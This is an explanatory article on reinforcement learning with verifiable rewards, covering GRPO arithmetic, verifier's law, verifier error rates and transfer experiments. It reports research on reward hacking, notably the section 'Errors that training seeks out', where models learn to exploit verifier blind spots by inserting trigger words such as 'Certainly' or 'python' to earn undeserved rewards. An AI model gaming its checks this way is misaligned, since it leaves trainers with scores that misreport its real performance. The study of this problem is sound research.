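# How reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards skews AI capability toward checkable domains

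## What training on checkable answers is

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each result, and the training procedure makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The program, called the verifier, can compare answers with a key, run software tests or check a proof, as long as no person has to read the work.

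Since late 2024, AI developers have relied heavily on this method, especially for mathematics and programming, and language models have improved fastest in those subjects. Many observers say that skills that can't be checked exactly, such as judgment or a sense of which research questions are worth asking, have lagged. A model's capability profile is its pattern of strengths and weaknesses at a given time, and the profile of recent models looks skewed toward tasks that a program can grade.

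### The stages that come before

RLVR comes late in a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). It learns from the token that actually came next, rather than from a reward. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, points out that continuing a webpage is different from doing what a user asks.

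Their remedy began with imitation. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained the pretrained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. Imitation involves no reward either.

The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, introduced a reward. The contractors ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which response a human judge would prefer. The language model then wrote new responses, and the reward model scored them. These scores, which were predictions of human preference, served as the reward, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher ones. This worked well enough that the contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred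 times larger.

OpenAI had good reason to want a learned judge. The paper's sample prompts include requests for a short story in which a bear befriends a seal and for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career, and neither has an answer key. Open-ended generation and brainstorming together made up about 57% of the customer prompts that the contractors categorized.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the paper that named RLVR, describes it as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a verification function in place of the reward model. A reward model predicts how much people will like a response, and a response can raise that predicted score without being any better. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the task was meant to require. A verifier is narrower and usually harder to fool, because it compares a result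 with a known answer or runs the code. Even so, Lambert and colleagues found cases of overoptimization against their own automatic checks on formatting instructions.

### One training step, with numbers

Models are most often updated from verdicts on their answers using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls GRPO the workhorse of current training of this kind. A single GRPO step is simple enough to calculate by hand.

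Suppose the problem is to count the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 5 nor 7. The answer is 686. The trainer has the model attempt the problem eight times, and because the model picks its tokens partly at random, the attempts differ. Say that two of them arrive at 686 and six do not. (A likely wrong answer is 658, which comes of subtracting the multiples of 35 twice.)

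The verifier now compares each final answer with 686 and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It does not check the working, so an attempt that reached 686 through two errors that cancel out would also score 1.

The next step compares each attempt with the group. The eight rewards have a mean of 0.25, which is also the model's pass rate on this problem, the share of its attempts that the verifier accepts. Two rewards lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Each attempt then receives a normalized score called its advantage:

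advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each of the two correct attempts has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each of the six wrong ones has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

Finally, the optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the two correct attempts more probable and those of the six wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to the advantages. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy. Training then continues with other problems.

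*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the general formula for right-or-wrong rewards. At a pass rate of p, a correct attempt gets +√((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A lone success among eight attempts gets +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. *SPPO* (2026) starts from the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven here instead of eight, so the two-in-eight example becomes +1.62 and −0.54.

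If all eight attempts at a problem fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the group's standard deviation directly scales the size of the GRPO update. It is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 for two successes in eight, and zero for a unanimous group. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous. This kind of training doesn't help a model with a task it never succeeds at, however good the verifier is, which is one reason the earlier training stages still matter.

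### o1, Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Rewarding a program for passing a check is an old idea in reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues cite several earlier uses with language models, including training on the results of running code. The approach became central to AI development within about five months.

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily as OpenAI used more computation for this training, and rose again when the model had more time to work on each problem. The gains were uneven across subjects. OpenAI did not say what supplied the reward, and CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, remarked at the time on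 how little the company had published about the training. We can only guess that o1 learned largely from checkable answers, though the guess is reasonable given where the model improved and what other developers did next.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, released the Tülu 3 models in November 2024, along with their data and code. Lambert and colleagues trained them by imitation, then on preferences, and finally with RLVR. The RLVR stage used 29,946 prompts. About half were math problems with known answers, and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A response earned 10 points if it passed and none otherwise.

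The gains were modest. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the last stage raised the score on grade-school mathematics from 84.3% to 87.6%, but the average across all evaluations rose only from 64.7 to 65.1. In a side experiment, the researchers added a reward model's score to the verifier's verdict, which made the results noisier and worse than using the verdict alone.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes the method on a much larger scale. In an experiment called R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it to imitate examples. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. A rule decided correctness by matching the final answer or running code against test cases. The model made 16 attempts at each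 question and 512 attempts in each training step. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts, far more than a team of contractors could read.

During this training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the paper, posted in January 2025, gives the final score as 71.0%.) Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Part of the rise came from a change made after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length and the score jumped. Still, the starting model was the same throughout and no human wrote out solutions for it to copy, so the result is clear evidence that the method can greatly improve a checkable skill.

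DeepSeek used rules instead of a learned reward model mainly because its researchers had observed that reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to close each loophole would also have required more computation and complicated the procedure. For mathematics, they could use rules, which needed no retraining.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek attributed the weak writing to the rule-based training's narrow focus on reasoning tasks, which is an early description of the skew by a developer. But the experiment can't show that this focus was the cause, because R1-Zero also skipped the imitation stage, where a model normally picks up much of its conversational style and prose.

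DeepSeek restored those stages for the finished model, R1. It trained R1 on thousands of readable examples, then on checkable problems, then on more examples that included writing. A last round of reinforcement learning combined rules for reasoning tasks with reward models for everything else. DeepSeek's own earlier model, V3, supplied the judgments for the helpfulness reward model by comparing 66,000 pairs of responses, so the reward model meant to represent human taste partly reflected V3's. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of that round's 1,700 steps because the researchers found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), similarly explains that rules came first, while the reasoning skills were still fragile, and that learned preferences became workable only once those skills were solid.

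### What makes a task easy or hard to check

Consider four pieces of work that someone might hand to a model: a long sum, a computer program, an essay and a business strategy.

A sum is the easy case because, given an answer key, checking it takes a fraction of a second, costs almost nothing and is nearly always accurate. A computer can often write both the problem and its key. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 programs that do this, covering algebra, graph problems, logic puzzles, games and tasks as simple as spelling a word backwards. Each program can generate practically unlimited new problems at a chosen difficulty, and none needs a human judge.

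The program is nearly as easy to check. Somebody has to write the tests, and they cover only the cases that person thought of, but a computer can then run them on any number of attempts. The tests don't measure whether another programmer could understand the code a year later.

A program can count the paragraphs in an essay, as in Tülu 3, but judging whether they are worth reading takes a human reader. Readers are slower and more expensive than programs, and two readers may well disagree. Developers can train a reward model to imitate readers' judgments, but a model trained on its scores may learn to score well without writing better essays.

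The business strategy is even harder to check. Its effect on the company may take years to show, and luck and competitors will also affect the result. The training step above requires running eight strategies from the same starting point and comparing each with the average, which no one can do with a real company. A panel of executives could grade the plans on paper, but the reward would then measure how well each plan persuades executives.

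A checkable domain is a field in which most results can be judged right or wrong quickly, cheaply and with few errors. A task is hard to check if people can judge the quality of the work only slowly, at high cost or with much disagreement. A single subject can include both checkable and hard-to-check tasks, and a better check can move a task from the second group to the first. Trainers can repeat the learning step millions of times if they have a good check, but otherwise they have to settle for a substitute.

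Models tend to do well at what developers can check, but training on checkable answers may not be the reason. Developers may have wanted mathematics and code most, and progress in writing or strategy may be harder to measure for the same reason that it is harder to reward. It is therefore unclear how much of the skew, if any, this training caused. It is also unclear whether the skew is favorable. Skills that help people check the work of AI systems may arrive early because of it, but so may the coding skill that speeds up AI research and cyberattacks.

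## Theory: why a fast and accurate check speeds up learning

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed what he called verifier's law. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* he claimed that a task becomes easier to train AI on in proportion to how easily someone can check the results, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He listed five properties that make a task verifiable:

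- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A trainer can check many solutions at the same time.
- The verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's example of a problem with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Most training problems in mathematics lack the last property, since an answer is either right or wrong.

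Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the same idea in terms of practice. In a passage reproduced on Willison's weblog in November (Willison, 2025), he said the environment must be resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). The first two conditions apply to the attempt, rather than to the check as Wei's properties do. A business strategy would not be resettable even if it could be graded perfectly. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes Karpathy as saying that verifiability drives the "jagged" frontier of progress in language models, and warns that verification might prove harder than training the models.

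In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, stated the principle that an AI system can build up and keep knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. He contrasted the chess computer Deep Blue, which tested moves by searching ahead, with earlier game-playing programs that became brittle as programmers added hand-written rules. RLVR doesn't give the model this ability to check itself, because the trainer holds the answer key and the model doesn't have it when it later works on a new problem.

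Neither Wei nor Karpathy offers a calculation, but the GRPO training step is simple enough to supply one.

### Problems that are too hard or too easy

Unanimous groups teach the model nothing, and how often they occur depends on the pass rate. If G attempts succeed independently, each with probability p, then

chance of a wasted group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

The chance that all eight attempts in a group get the same result is 0.8% at a pass rate of 50%, 10% at 25%, and 92% at 1%. Larger groups lower this chance only slowly. At a pass rate of 1%, all 64 attempts in a group of 64 still fail 53% of the time.

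*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a small model on only 190 math problems, each of which it had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model dominated the updates. Trainers therefore discard such problems. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, recommends sampling until every problem in the batch has both successes and failures, and this reached the same performance faster. The supply of useful problems also shrinks during training, because the model learns to solve more of them on every attempt.

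A low pass rate slows learning even when a group does contain a success. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed an idealized GRPO with a perfect verifier and no limits on the size of an update. For a single problem, they found that

speed of improvement ∝ [p(1 − p)]^1.5

The right-hand side is 0.125 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.00099 at 1%, so the model improves about 127 times more slowly on the harder problem.

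*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems that the model almost never solves the dead zone. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems within 16 attempts. The paper's remedy is to give the model the start of a reference solution and let it finish, which requires somebody to have written one. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) offers rougher evidence of the same difficulty, a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance. Weaker models fail more often anyway, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the lost signal.

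Rad and colleagues' calculation treats each problem separately, but practicing on easier problems may help a model start solving harder ones. A supply of problems graded by difficulty is therefore valuable in itself. Mathematics and programming have contests at every level, and programs like those in Reasoning Gym can generate new problems at a chosen difficulty. Business strategy has no comparable supply. Some of the skew might therefore come from the supply of problems, even if the checks were equally good across domains.

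### How much one verdict can tell

A pass or a fail doesn't carry much information. The standard measure is the bit, which is what someone learns from a fair coin toss. Before the verifier returns its verdict on an attempt with pass rate p, the expected information in the verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and about 0.08 bits at 1%. At 1%, a pass provides 6.6 bits, but only one attempt in a hundred passes, and each failure provides just 0.014 bits.

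H(p) is an upper limit, and the model may learn less. A graded score raises that limit, which is one reason for Wei's fifth property. If eight programs all fail but pass different numbers of tests, a trainer who rewards partial success can still rank them, so the model can learn from the group.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of its duration. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem, by contrast, might take 10,000 tokens to yield at most one bit, and an attempt at a long software task might take a million. With 10,000-token attempts, pretraining provides 30,000 times as much information per token as RL at the most informative pass rate, and about 370,000 times as much at a pass rate of 1%.

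Ord cautions that a model may learn less than the ceiling allows, and that knowing whether a task succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on the internet. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to Ord and to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who made a similar calculation, builds on the second caveat. It argues that most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task, while every bit from a verifier concerns success. That would explain how reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, and also why it works only on models that are already strong, since a few bits aren't enough to learn a language from scratch. The essay is openly speculative and doesn't measure how much of pretraining's information is irrelevant, but a simple count of bits doesn't easily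 explain such fast gains.

A separate dispute is about how much models improve as developers use more computation for training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published benchmark results to estimate that matching the gain from letting a model compute 100 times longer when someone uses it takes 10,000 times more training computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. If the shortage of bits stayed constant, it wouldn't explain Ord's estimate, because it would multiply the computation needed for every gain by the same factor.

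The shortage of information affects any task with one reward at the end, including essay writing, and it skews capability toward tasks with short attempts. A model that spends a month on a project gets at most one bit of information a month, even if the check is perfect.

### What random errors cost

Real checks make mistakes. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of correct attempts that it rejects. A correct attempt then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − b, and a wrong attempt earns it with probability a. On average, the correct attempt is ahead by

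(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Errors in the check scale the training signal by the gap between the average reward for a correct answer and the average reward for a wrong one, which would be 1 with a perfect check. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assuming that error rates are the same for every problem and response and that errors are independent of the model's random choices. If the gap is zero, the check is no better than chance, and if it is negative, training favors wrong answers.

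As an illustration, a decent test suite might have a = b = 0.05 and a weak judge of essays a = b = 0.3, which gives factors of 0.9 and 0.4. The number of extra attempts needed to make up for the errors depends on what limits learning. Suppose first that the trainer uses enough attempts per update for luck to average out. At a pass rate of 50%, the analysis by Rad and colleagues then makes the speed of learning proportional to the factor, so the trainer needs about 1.1 times as many attempts with the tests as with an error-free check, and 2.5 times as many with the judge.

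Suppose instead that luck dominates, because attempts differ in countless ways that have nothing to do with being right. The number of attempts needed for an equally reliable update then grows with the variance of the rewards divided by the square of the factor. The verifier accepts a share q = a + (1 − a − b)p of all attempts, and the multiple is

q(1 − q) / [(1 − a − b)² p(1 − p)]

The table gives the attempts needed as a multiple of what a perfect check would need at the same pass rate.

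| Check | 1 − a − b | Pass rate 50%, luck averages out | Pass rate 50%, luck dominates | Pass rate 1%, luck dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test suite | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 7 |
| Essay judge | 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 134 |

The last column is much worse because wrong attempts outnumber right ones by 99 to 1. Even with the test suite, only 16% of the attempts that pass are correct, and with the judge only 2%. GRPO makes this worse because it gives a lone pass a large weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that this weight doesn't depend on the attempt's content, so a wrong attempt that passes by mistake counts as much as a correct one. By this arithmetic, an accurate check matters most on problems the model rarely solves.

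Measured error rates are fairly close to these. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based answer checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, which gives a factor of 0.90. A language model acting as the judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a factor of 0.50. Rule-based checkers recognize 86% to 93% of correct math answers, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, where the same answer can take many more forms.

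Training runs partly support the theory. Rad and colleagues injected errors into the tests for a Python programming task and found that accuracy rose when the factor was positive and fell when it was negative. In their idealized model, errors change how long learning takes but not the final result. With limited training, errors change the final result too. Gupta and Joshi report that runs with a factor of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the verdicts on 40% of the questions were flipped, close to the 75.9% it reached without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, which the theory doesn't predict.

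In one surveyed study, researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. The factor was zero, so the model should have learned nothing, yet its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the update rule amplified behaviors the model already had. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could complete the text of 54.6% of them when given the first 60%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but gains by this model on this benchmark are poor evidence that a reward was effective.

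### Errors that training seeks out

Suppose a verifier accepts any answer containing a certain word, and the model uses that word once in a thousand attempts. An audit before training would find a false-positive rate of about 0.1% and a nearly perfect factor of 0.999. But every attempt with the word passes, so it gets a positive advantage whenever another attempt in its group fails. Training makes the word more common, the false-positive rate climbs toward 1, and the factor falls toward 0. Random errors can't grow this way because the model can't do anything to make them more likely.

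Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums of decimal numbers, where they could always compute the true answer. They trained two small models with verifiers that made different kinds of errors. Random errors only delayed learning. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and improvement stalled because almost every attempt earned the same reward.

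When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, though its accuracy leveled off below that of clean training. The trigger word "python" did far more damage. The model began writing code it couldn't run and then gave an arbitrary number, and Gupta and Joshi report 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. The outcome depended on how often the model initially produced the trigger and how much better those attempts scored than the others. The initial error rate didn't predict it.

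Systematic false negatives did less harm, because the model could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the model stopped using that format. According to Gupta and Joshi, a verifier that rejected English answers led a model to answer in Chinese.

A systematic error is dangerous only if the model can find and repeat it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training three families of models with ordinary test suites that were too lenient. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow in any family, and it shrank in one. In one run, though, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. Models that search harder for a way to pass might exploit such gaps more.

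### Making a task checkable in advance

People can make a task easier to check. Wei points out that anyone with the answer key can check a competition problem immediately, and that good tests save a programmer from reading code line by line. In the earlier counting problem, a checker with the key can confirm 686 at a glance, while one without it has to redo the whole count. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls keys and tests privileged information, because the trainer has them and the model doesn't.

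Preparing a check in advance saves time because the trainer does it only once. If an engineer spends an hour writing tests for a problem and the model then attempts it 1,600 times, that works out to 2.25 seconds of human time per attempt. A teacher who spent ten minutes grading each of 1,600 essays would need about 267 hours.

Preparation can also go wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming exercises. For some tasks, preparation achieves little. Wei's example is a novel diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but researchers would need years to test on a general population. Even simple facts can be hard to verify. Sutton (2001) observed that it is easy to say that there is a book on the table but very complex to spell out what would verify it.

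### Whether checking is easier than doing

Verifier's law is appealing because of tasks such as Sudoku, where finding a solution takes much longer than checking it. Wei acknowledges that this isn't universal. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

Computer science has clearer examples of checking being harder than producing. Writing a program that stops is easy, but Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A computer can easily multiply two large primes, but there is no known efficient way to confirm that a large number is the product of exactly two primes without being given the factors.

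A checker doesn't have to handle every case. It can accept only programs that obviously stop or that come with a proof, and reject everything else. Trainers can likewise leave out problems they can't check. This is a good answer to the objection about programs that stop, but it still skews the model toward checkable problems, since the model gets no practice on the ones left out.

The reply is weaker when flaws are concentrated where the checker doesn't look. Someone who is shown a security hole in a program can usually confirm it, but confirming that there are no holes means considering every input an attacker might try. A second AI system could help by finding holes for people to confirm, which turns the hard check into a series of easy ones. Whether that is enough depends on how many holes the search misses. Missed holes don't appear on a list of known failures, so a short list is only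 weak reassurance. With the broken verifiers of Egashira and colleagues, training pushed models into the verifier's blind spots even though the models had no intention of deceiving anyone.

### Theories that take centuries to check

The history of astronomy suggests that experiments and observations can take a very long time to settle a scientific question, so they may help AI learn science less than people sometimes expect. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes around the sun. If he was right, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but ancient astronomers saw no shift, and nobody measured one until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838. When Copernicus revived the idea in 1543, his model was neither more accurate than Ptolemy's nor clearly simpler. If he had relied on a verifier that scored theories by their predictions, the score would not have been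 a reason to continue.

The same line of reasoning can also succeed once and fail the next time. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, with a planet they named Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Mercury's orbit wasn't explained until general relativity in 1915. Nobody in the 1860s could have graded the Vulcan proposal correctly by looking at the reasoning behind it.

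This is a strong argument about choosing between theories, but much scientific work is easier to check. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where Neptune should be, and Johann Galle found it on the first night he looked. Astronomers also accepted that the Earth moves long before the decisive measurement in 1838, so they could judge well without it. No one knows how to write that judgment as a program that returns a reward.

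### What the law leaves open

Nobody has measured how the ease of training on a task varies with its verifiability, and Wei, who calls the two "proportional", gives no scale for either. The calculations above don't show proportionality either, because the number of attempts needed can grow with the inverse of 1 − a − b or with its inverse square, and the pass rate matters as much as the check.

His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of those are easy to check. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few of them for comparison. The law is also difficult to refute because it only covers tasks that are possible to solve. For example, factoring the enormous numbers used in encryption is extremely easy to check, but no AI system can do it. A defender of the law can say that the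 task isn't solvable, but it is more informative to say that the pass rate is zero, so there are no correct answers to reward, even with a perfect verifier.

The theory also doesn't cover how far gains transfer to other tasks. Every formula here describes the task that earns the reward, but a model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update on a math problem may also change how it writes an essay, for better or worse. Ord expects the gains to be narrow. He points to DeepMind's game-playing agents, for which training on one Atari game usually impeded learning another. The comparison is loose, because those agents started with no knowledge, while a language model starts from pretraining on every subject people write about. Training experiments are needed to measure the transfer. If practice on checkable problems improves judgment and writing nearly as much as it improves mathematics,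 then large differences between checks would produce only a small skew.

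## Training experiments: does practice on mathematics and code improve other skills?

Transfer, the improvement in one skill that comes from training on another, is hard to measure by comparing finished models. Developers usually train a mathematics model on mathematics problems with a verifier, and a chat model on open-ended requests with a reward model. If the chat model is better at conversation, the difference could come from either the prompts or the reward.

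In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately. They started every main run from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it on 5,000 prompts for 15 passes using PPO. PPO is an older relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with a learned forecast of its reward instead of with a group of other attempts. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions on several mostly scientific subjects, or chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a verifier with an answer key or a reward model without one.

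Two of the tests in the table, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, measure conversation. In both, a language model compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won. AlpacaEval's score also corrects for response length. The AIME column averages scores from three years of the competition.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
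|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

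All five runs ended within about two points of each other on MATH-500, but on AlpacaEval the best run scored twice as high as the worst.

### How much carried over to conversation

Training only on competition mathematics problems, with a verifier, substantially improved chat performance. It raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, 45% of the 56.9-point gain from training on chat. On Arena-Hard, it produced 71% of the gain from training on chat.

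Some of the gain probably comes from learning to finish an answer, rather than from better conversational skill. A pretrained model hasn't learned to answer a question and then stop. The starting model hit the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of the Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics. Training that rewards finished answers would fix this, whatever the subject.

A smaller experiment supports that reading. Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat with a reward model raised it to 35.1. On Arena-Hard, the mathematics run gained 1.2 points and the chat run 19.9. The Llama model also learned little mathematics (43.6 to 46.8 on MATH-500), so it had less to transfer. But developers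 usually teach a model to follow instructions before they apply RLVR, as DeepSeek did with R1, so the Llama results may reflect commercial models better than the Qwen results do.

More practice on checkable questions didn't improve conversation either. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many web questions with the same kind of verifier, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Changing the reward helped more when one response to a prompt could be better than another. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on competition problems and 12.7 on web questions.

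The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because no person rated any of the conversations. The chat run was trained with a reward model and graded by another language model, so it may have partly learned to produce answers that such models score highly. When Yin and colleagues changed the judge from Qwen2-72B to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the scores of 29.9 and 61.2 fell to 8.9 and 21.9. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. The chat-trained model also wrote longer answers, though it still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting.

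### Mathematics without a verifier

The other result is that the chat run improved at mathematics almost as much as the run trained on mathematics with a verifier. It gained 7.6 points on MATH-500, compared with 8.2, even though its reward model never saw an answer key and only 4.4% of its prompts, about 220, involved mathematics or statistics. The two runs also gained almost equally in programming. The mathematics result is harder to explain under the usual account of the skew, which holds that models became good at mathematics because trainers could check it. On that account, removing the check should remove most of the gain.

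Yin and colleagues sorted the mistakes on MATH-500 and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems to 19.6% with the verifier and 20.0% with chat. Misformatted answers were rare from the start, so better formatting doesn't explain the gains. A repeat on an 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The mathematics run scored 82.4 and the chat run 81.0, with AlpacaEval scores of 35.6 and 63.6 respectively.

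In these experiments, training with the verifier produced a skew mainly because conversational skill lagged. Mathematics didn't improve much more than it did with the reward model.

The near-tie in mathematics has two plausible and compatible explanations. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode something about correctness, in which case training still rewarded correct answers. The model may also have had most of the ability after pretraining and needed little further training to use it. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH-500 score to 76.4, more than half of the gain, and other researchers had already raised a Qwen model's mathematics score with random rewards.

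Neither settles what happens in a long training run on hard problems. On AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, the chat run improved by 4.0 points and the verifier run by 6.6. Each run had 60 updates and about 61,000 attempts, with responses of at most 3,072 tokens. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 86 times as many attempts. DeepSeek used preference rewards for R1 only in a short final phase, to avoid reward hacking. A reward model may therefore do as well as a verifier for 60 updates and much worse for 10,000. If so, a verifier's main advantage is that trainers can keep using it, and short experiments like these would miss most of its effect.

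### Transfer between checkable subjects

Checkable tasks involve different skills that don't all improve together. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 automatically checkable problems in six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and predicting what a piece of code does without running it. To measure transfer, they trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter model on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time and tested each resulting model on all six.

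Mathematics, code and science improved after practice in almost any subject. Logic, tables and code prediction improved mainly after practice in the same subject, even though their checks were just as good. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the base models were pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning on nearly anything could bring those skills out, while the less familiar skills had to be learned. They did not test this hypothesis by varying the pretraining data, but it fits Yin and colleagues' results well. The two subjects in which chat practice matched the verifier, mathematics and code, both improve after practice on almost anything. The near-tie may therefore be better evidence about how Qwen models learn mathematics than about whether reward models can replace verifiers in general.

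Practice in other subjects helped with easier tests, such as MATH-500 and HumanEval, but much less with harder ones, AIME in mathematics and LiveCodeBench in programming. Doing well on the hardest problems seems to require direct practice.

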